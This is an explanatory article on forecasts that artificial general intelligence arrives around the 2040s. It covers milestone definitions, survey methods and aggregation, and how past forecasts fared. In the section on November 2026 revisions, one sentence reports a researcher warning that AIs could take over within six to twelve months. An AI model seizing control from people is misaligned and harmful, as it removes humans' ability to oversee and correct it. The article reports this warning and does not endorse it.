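# Forecasts of AGI in the 2040s and the argument that it is harder to build than optimists expect

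## What a forecast of AGI in the 2040s claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about everything the human mind can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and forecasters disagree widely about when anyone will succeed. Several company leaders expect it before 2030. The economist William Nordhaus thinks it might take more than a century, according to Ege Erdil's essay for the research group Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil himself estimated about twenty years in April 2025. By November 2026 he had moved his forecast to 2040, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

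People who forecast AGI for roughly the 2040s think that it is physically possible and that someone will probably build it. They also think the remaining problems are more numerous, or harder, than forecasters who expect AGI sooner assume.

A forecast of AGI in the 2040s accepts that AGI is possible. The claim that it is impossible requires some ingredient of human thought that no machine could ever reproduce. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, rejects any such ingredient. He defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism": he accepts that AI is improving fast and doubts only the speed and scale that others predict. They expect AI to take over most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and to far surpass humans at virtually every cognitive task soon afterwards. Someone who forecasts AGI in the 2040s disagrees with them mainly about timing.

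Another view is that AI may become very capable soon but will spread slowly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On this view, the delay comes after the machine works, while firms and professions adapt to it, whereas people who forecast AGI in the 2040s expect the machine itself to come late. A person can expect both delays.

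### The events that forecasters put dates on

Forecasters attach their dates to different events, and it matters a good deal whether the event includes physical work. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", according to the survey wording that the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. This includes roofing and nursing as well as accounting. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Researchers give much later dates for occupations than for tasks, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes as puzzling, since an occupation is just a bundle of tasks.

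Other milestones exclude physical work. Erdil forecasts the full automation of remote work, meaning AI that can do every job people can do from home, and in a 2025 interview with Patel he specified that he meant "literally everything". He cites an estimate that these jobs account for 46% of US wages.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, so a system that did everything a good lawyer does at ten times the lawyer's price would not count.

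Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, runs two questions that readers often confuse. The weaker is Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human) at the level of a prize that existed for this;
- score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences;
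- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

None of this requires a robot, but the stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, does. It combines a two-hour Turing test, in which the participants exchange text, images and audio, with requirements that include assembling a model car. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the robot requirement could delay the date until long after AI can do remote jobs. It also considers the definition too loose, since a system could meet every criterion and still be unable to pursue a long project or have a new scientific idea.

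Some people define the milestone by AI's effect on the world. Ord's "transformative AI" is, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its aims were hostile to ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He lists no physical tasks, though doubling technological progress would presumably require a lot of laboratory work by people or machines. Another such milestone is US economic growth above 5% a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median for that as 2055–2060, ten to fifteen years after his date for remote work, while his colleague Matthew Barnett said 2035–2040. Erdil's forecast can therefore fall in the 2040s or the late 2050s, depending on the milestone.

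Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives the most demanding definition. In January 2026 he described AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He meant the best that any human has done, such as finding a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or creating a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence at the level of elite athletes. Gary Marcus (2026) transcribes and endorses these remarks in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

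At the other extreme, Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that existing systems already qualify as AGI. He would use a slightly stricter standard but agrees that this is debatable.

### Medians and spreads

The year a forecaster names is usually a median, the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening. The full forecast spreads probability over many years, and for AGI that spread is very wide.

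A single median year doesn't show how widely a forecast spreads its probability. In April 2025, Erdil's median for full automation of remote work was about twenty years away, around 2045. He also gave about a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years, which he expected if the growth of AI revenue did not slow down. His forecast therefore put about 30% of the probability before 2035, 20% between 2035 and 2045, and the remaining half after that.

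A constant yearly chance of full automation fits both of Erdil's numbers. Let *p* be the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened already. A 30% chance over ten years means that (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.7, so *p* is about 3.5%. After twenty years the total chance is 1 − 0.965^20, or about 51%, which matches Erdil's median. After forty years it is about 76%. Erdil did not derive his forecast this way, but the arithmetic gives a fair idea of what he was claiming. He thought full automation had roughly a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, starting immediately, so he did not rule out its arrival before the 2040s. Arrival in 2033 would have surprised him but would hardly have refuted his forecast.

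Forecasts with early medians have long tails too. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As the forecast stood earlier in 2026, the most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave about a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. Even the forecaster with the long timeline gave a 30% chance that it would come within the next decade. Ord thinks part of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of much the same probability distribution.

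He also observes that when a forecast names a year, the public takes it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points of the spread. For example, a summary could say that surveyed researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

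Some medians are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. The panel gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 under the same assumption, so its median without the assumption would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

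### How developers make current systems

Many arguments for a later date concern specific steps in how developers build AI now. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start as networks containing billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts each next fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, lists the ingredients as data, algorithms and computing power, and notes that models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. Researchers measure that power in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

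In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when nobody can dispute the score, as with arithmetic or software that has to pass tests. Much ordinary work has no indisputable score. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an employee may get conflicting feedback from several people on a job that has more than one good outcome.

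Developers can also spend more computing power when the model answers. A "reasoning model" writes out its reasoning at length before it replies, and each extra line takes time and money. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It searches the web or runs code, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Both use far more computing power per answer than a plain chatbot does, which is one reason Erdil expects AI to become slower and more expensive as people give it harder tasks. The computing power used to build a model (training compute) is therefore counted separately from the power used to run it (inference compute), and a forecast can depend on either.

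Once training ends, the numbers inside a model do not change until the developer trains it again. The model can use notes and documents that someone gives it, but it does not improve from a month on the job as a new employee would. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning. Hassabis counts it among the unsolved problems, along with memory and reliable reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

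### Who expects what

A median in the 2040s did not always count as a long timeline. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, on how the terms have shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected AGI in ten to twenty years, and people with "long" ones saw no sign of it in the next thirty, if it came this century at all. In 2025, Erdil's timeline of twenty years put him at the slow end of the field, though he remarked that most people in the world would find it aggressive.

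| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | Median 2047 | 80,000 Hours |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | Forethought |
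| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | Stronger question, with robotics | Median 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Gary Marcus | About the end of May 2026 | Hassabis's January definition | Not this decade | Marcus |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026–27, almost certainly by 2030 | Forethought |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
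| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Patel |

Many of these people have changed their forecasts, sometimes to later dates and sometimes to earlier ones. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published at least two precise forecasts using roughly comparable definitions. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the sample who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

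Progress in AI that writes software drove much of the change. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, use a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote on 5 March that the software forecasts she had made on 14 January already felt much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

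Hassabis's forecast has shortened about as fast as anyone's. He spoke of five to ten years in January 2026, of 2030 give or take a year in May, and of two to three years in October. Unusually, he pairs the strictest definition of AGI with one of the earliest dates. He may have relaxed that definition since January. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities and leaves out the athletes in his January definition. Marcus, who shares the January definition, thinks AGI is not even close.

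Forecasters revised their estimates again in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, collects the reactions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now warns that AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Zvi puts the chance of superintelligent AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also complains that many of those who revised their forecasts were reacting to things they should have taken into account months earlier.

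Erdil made a smaller revision, moving his median about five years earlier between April 2025 and November 2026. He still expects much slower progress than Kokotajlo does. When the two met on Patel's podcast, they agreed on more than their host had expected. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about the software-only singularity, a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI software without a matching growth in chips. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

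## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

Several groups have asked AI researchers when they expect AGI to arrive, and the answers are the best-known evidence for AGI in the 2040s. Unlike Kokotajlo and Erdil, most AI researchers haven't spent years thinking about the question.

Researchers were forecasting AGI in the 2040s a decade before ChatGPT. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040–2050, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075.

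Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has since run a larger survey four times. She asks researchers when they expect HLMI, which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

| Round | When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
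| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates for the first three rounds. The dates for 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account of the results on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the size of each sample. The HLMI date from the 2022 survey is 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and Portfolio repeats it, but *Thousands of AI Authors* gives 2060.

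The newest row gives researchers' answers from December 2024, which AI Impacts published about 21 months later, in September 2026. The 2042 estimate therefore predates the revisions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and others made in 2026. Nobody has published the same population's current views. The survey's trend suggests an earlier date, but several prominent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, so guessing a number would be rash.

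### How the date has moved

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. By December 2024 it had moved another five years earlier.

The passage of time alone should push the forecast date later. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, as in the constant rate that fits Erdil's 2025 forecast, the median stays the same number of years away, so the date moves a year later for each year that passes without AGI. The researchers' median was 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. Either the researchers learned something that outweighed the passage of time, or different people answered. Grace and colleagues checked the second possibility for 2023, when they expanded their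 survey from two publication venues to six, and found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones.

It is less clear what researchers learned between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that would justify bringing their forecast for high-level machine intelligence forward by thirteen years. The surveyors also asked when AI will be able to do specific things, such as fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or install the wiring in a house. The dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected in less than ten years, so their dates had little room to move, but a one-year average shift is still weak support for such a large change in the overall forecast.

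Of the 18 tasks in the first survey, in 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer rounds and 3 had earlier ones, even though researchers had come to expect a machine that can do everything sooner. Part of this may be an artefact, because the surveyors kept every old task on the list, including any they thought AI could already do.

Opinions about what would follow HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2023. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. In 2016 the answers were 10% and 50%. The typical researcher expects AGI later than people who think it is coming soon, and also doubts that far more capable systems will follow quickly.

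### How individual answers become one date

The year in a headline about the survey is the product of several steps, and no researcher need have given it as an answer.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace's team fits a smooth curve to them to estimate that person's probability of HLMI by each year. The team then averages the probabilities across respondents, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, though two of the three would strongly disagree with it.

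A few respondents gave enormous numbers of years, which would distort the simpler method of averaging the years themselves. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, found that the mean answer for an even chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of any one extreme answer, because a probability must be between 0% and 100%.

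The drawback of averaging is that the result depends little on how sure a sceptic is. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the first person drops to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the combined probability would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. He could not use that method here because so many of the fitted curves give a probability of practically zero or one for a given year, and a single such value forces the whole result to that extreme.

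Fitting smooth curves to respondents' answers introduces errors. Grace's team uses the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so generally cannot match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% probability. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, which made little difference to the combined result.

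The wording of the question had a large effect on the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), such as 50%. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, such as 20. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but the first put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years after the survey, and the second put it at 2057, 34 years after. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

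In the raw answers, the median respondent in the half that named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median respondent in the half that named probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The pattern recurs throughout the survey. For example, the typical respondent who named probabilities gave a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be fully automated by 2043, while about 85% of those who named years chose an earlier date for the same chance.

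A random choice between two forms therefore shifts the date by seventeen years, more than the thirteen-year change between 2022 and 2023. That change is probably still real, since the surveyors used both forms in both rounds, and even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. But the effect of the form suggests that most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out starting from the numbers on the form.

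### Tasks against occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is larger still, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they offer some possibilities. Respondents may think of an occupation as more than its tasks. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. And before answering the question about full automation, respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

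The last of these explanations seems the most promising. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will presumably give a late date for automating all jobs, while those who simply read "every task" may picture ordinary tasks and forget the awkward ones. If so, the HLMI dates are too early as answers to the literal question, which includes the awkward tasks. They might still be the better guide to AGI, if that means a machine that thinks as well as people do, because many of the jobs that come to mind as the last to be automated depend more on manual work or a human presence than on thought. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a survey could easily do so by asking people to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

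Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would get there in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than to the 93 they gave for full automation of labour. The calculation is crude because it assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far, which people who expect AGI in the 2040s or later tend to dispute.

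Respondents are also sharply divided over the full automation of occupations. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who put the chance near zero and another who put it near certainty. The aggregate forecast of an even chance by 2116 averages these two groups, and few people in either would give that forecast themselves.

Journalists and researchers have reported the HLMI date far more often than the other one. Adamczewski thinks this gives a one-sided picture, so he merged the answers to both questions into a single curve. He also used the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average.

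| Curve from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His version of the original method gives 2110 for occupations where the published paper has 2116.)

The merged median is 2073, which moves the survey's forecast out of the 2040s. The merged curve also reaches 80% sooner than either of the curves it combines, because it uses the middle respondent's probability for each year instead of the average. A few confident researchers raise the average in early years, and a few firm sceptics lower it in late years. Using the middle respondent removes both effects, so the curve starts rising later and reaches high probabilities sooner.

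Neither change is clearly right. He has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the average, and only moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement. Merging makes sense if the gap comes only from how the questions were worded, because two bad measurements of the same quantity are better than one. If respondents had a different event in mind for each question, the merged date of 2073 doesn't estimate either one. His firmest recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree. A quarter of them would give less than a 1% chance that machines could do everything by 2048, and another quarter would give more than 60%.

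### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month, including both experts and superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, a wider range than in the AI Impacts surveys, which go to researchers who have published technical papers.

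In the Forecasting Research Institute's round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

Neither year is an unconditional median, since half of 80% is 40%. If one person gave the median answer to every question, their conditional 25% chance by 2039 would become an unconditional 20%, and their 75% chance by 2065 would become 60%. Their unconditional chance would pass 50% around 2057. This only approximates the panel's view, because the person who gave the median answer to the first question may not have given the median answer to the second.

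The question also defines the arrival of AGI as the point when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. A panelist who thought AGI would be built in 2040 but that colleagues would disagree about it for another five years should therefore answer 2045. Some researchers think AGI already exists and others think it is nowhere close, so such a delay is plausible, though its length is very uncertain.

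HLMI, as defined in the AI Impacts survey, is harder to achieve than the milestone this panel forecast, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, so it should come later. Yet researchers in December 2024 gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, while the panel's experts in spring 2026 put the easier milestone at 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. Differences between the respondents and between the questionnaires evidently affect the forecasts more than the definitions do.

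The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panelists when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups thus expect it to take about twenty more years to get from there to an AI that can do nearly everything in every desk job. Forecasters who expect AGI soon think it will take only a few years, partly because AI that can do such software tasks would speed up AI research. The panel's AGI dates depend on this speedup not happening or not being enough.

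Panelists have been slow to change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. They may have already taken most of the news into account, or the small change may reflect inertia, but the scale is too coarse to tell which.

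The averages hide a lot of disagreement here as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that panelists were asked in 2025 how likely it was that, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

### Groups that expect AGI sooner

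Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast at any time, so its medians do not become outdated as survey results do. In February 2026, the median for the stronger AGI question was 2033, seventeen years before the expert panel's conditional median, even though the Metaculus question requires a robot. Metaculus forecasters had moved their dates later during 2025, so their forecasts do not move earlier with every product launch. But people who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus are likely to find rapid progress plausible.

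A poll from October 2026 produced even earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% said that nobody could ever build it. The very small sample and loose definition make this weak evidence about AGI as forecasts for the 2040s define it, but it is the most recent poll of researchers, nearly two years newer than the AI Impacts answers.

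The same respondents were much more doubtful about present methods. Just over 52% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26% said present methods might be enough, and 19% said they are enough.

An earlier and more prominent survey on that subject comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In the survey for its presidential panel report (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People who expect AGI late often cite this figure. It supports their claim that something is missing, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive, because a researcher can think that scaling will fail and also that someone will find the missing idea next year.

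In the Cybernews survey, the shares add up to 66% of researchers saying that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 52% saying that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Because these total 118%, at least 18% must have said both. Some of them may think that the breakthrough has already happened. Even if scaling is not enough, a forecast of AGI in the 2040s also requires an estimate of how long the missing discoveries will take, which neither survey provides.

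### Who answers, and what their answers are worth

Only 15% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 took the survey. A commenter replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened it and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized the survey. Both criticisms were about the figures for human extinction, but the commenter's objection applies to dates too, because a researcher who thinks AGI is a fantasy has little reason to spend 15 minutes saying when it will arrive.

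Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% is a normal response rate for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it predicted only about 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. A recent, larger survey of AI researchers got 4%. Grace's invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and she paid respondents so that people without a special interest would take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit once they saw what the survey was about. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

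These replies are a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but they are weaker on dates, since someone can expect AGI early without worrying about it. Grace's one piece of direct evidence on timing is that people who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. Correcting for that would make the forecast date earlier.

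A second distortion probably works in the same direction and is getting worse. The response rate fell to 10% in 2024, and the researchers who run the survey think that employees of the leading AI companies are underrepresented, according to Portfolio. The survey finds people through published papers, and these companies publish less than they used to, so it reaches fewer and fewer of the people who have used the newest systems before release. But those people have careers, and often shares, that depend on AGI arriving soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a milder version of this worry about AI researchers in general, who may have entered the field because they were optimistic about it, which would make the survey's dates too early. It is unknown which of the two distortions is larger.

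AI researchers may have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". A specialist in computer vision knows what is hard about computer vision, but the date of AGI also depends on electricity supplies, investment and what governments do. If limited knowledge of these other factors skewed the experts' forecasts, superforecasters would probably give rather different dates. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the two groups' dates were within three years of each other. That is mildly reassuring, though superforecasters know that they are not AI specialists and may have deferred to those who are.

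The seventeen-year gap between the two versions of the HLMI question is harder to excuse. If researchers could forecast HLMI as reliably as an engineer can estimate the load on a bridge, rephrasing the question would not change their answers this much. The survey is good evidence that few researchers find AGI in the 2040s a strange idea, and that a large minority expect it much sooner or much later, but it gives little reason to prefer 2042 to 2035 or 2055.

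In the AI Impacts replies, Grace calls the survey answers rough estimates and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable. She would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model. Without one, she argues, governments still have to decide how fast to regulate AI, and every such decision depends on a guess about the future. She adds that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official is in charge.

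## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. The founders of the field expected it far too soon, while most forecasters of the past few years expected less progress than happened. Correcting today's forecasts for past mistakes could therefore make them later or earlier, depending on which group's mistakes the correction is based on.

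### The optimism of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. No computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved.

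In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs and those that had already failed.

This pattern gives some reason to doubt forecasts of AGI in the 2040s. Erdil's date was about twenty years away in April 2025, and the surveyed researchers' date for HLMI was 18 years away in December 2024. Both could still be right, but people seem to predict AGI in "about twenty years" in every decade, whatever the evidence. Forecasts of 2028 don't fit this pattern, though Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast for chess also failed.

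Simon and Minsky had hardly any record of progress to extrapolate from, so their errors are weak evidence against today's forecasts, which extrapolate from years of measurements. But forecasters could easily repeat one of their mistakes. Simon and Newell had written a program that proved theorems of logic, and they took its success at something people find intellectually hard as a sign that machines would soon match other human abilities. Recognising a face or walking across a cluttered room turned out to be much harder for machines than proving theorems.

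### The 2022 tournament

Most of the recent errors were instead underestimates of progress. They are more relevant to forecasts of AGI in the 2040s, because many of the people who made them belong to the same groups that now give late dates for AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts from a tournament the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the specialists had given it 8.6%.

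Three other questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. They covered competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and comprehension of long texts. AI did better than expected on all three. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the specialists had given them 24.6%.

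The participants were too optimistic about clean energy, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors about AI. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted.

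Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the rule. The institute says the rule did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. People who expect AGI soon tend to argue from trends, so this result favours their method, provided the trends they extend lead towards AGI.

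### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with about eighteen months of results. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

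Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a different survey and gives a more favorable assessment of the forecasters. The table combines results from both surveys with one from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, LiveCodeBench Pro of programming-contest problems, Cybench of hacking exercises, and OSWorld of simple tasks on a computer.

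| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| FrontierMath | Survey median: 40% at end of 2025 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
| Cybench | Survey median: 62% at end of 2025 | 82% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld | Survey median: 60% at end of 2025 | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
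| Time horizon at 80% success | Expert median: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% at end of 2025 | 5.7% | Todd |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

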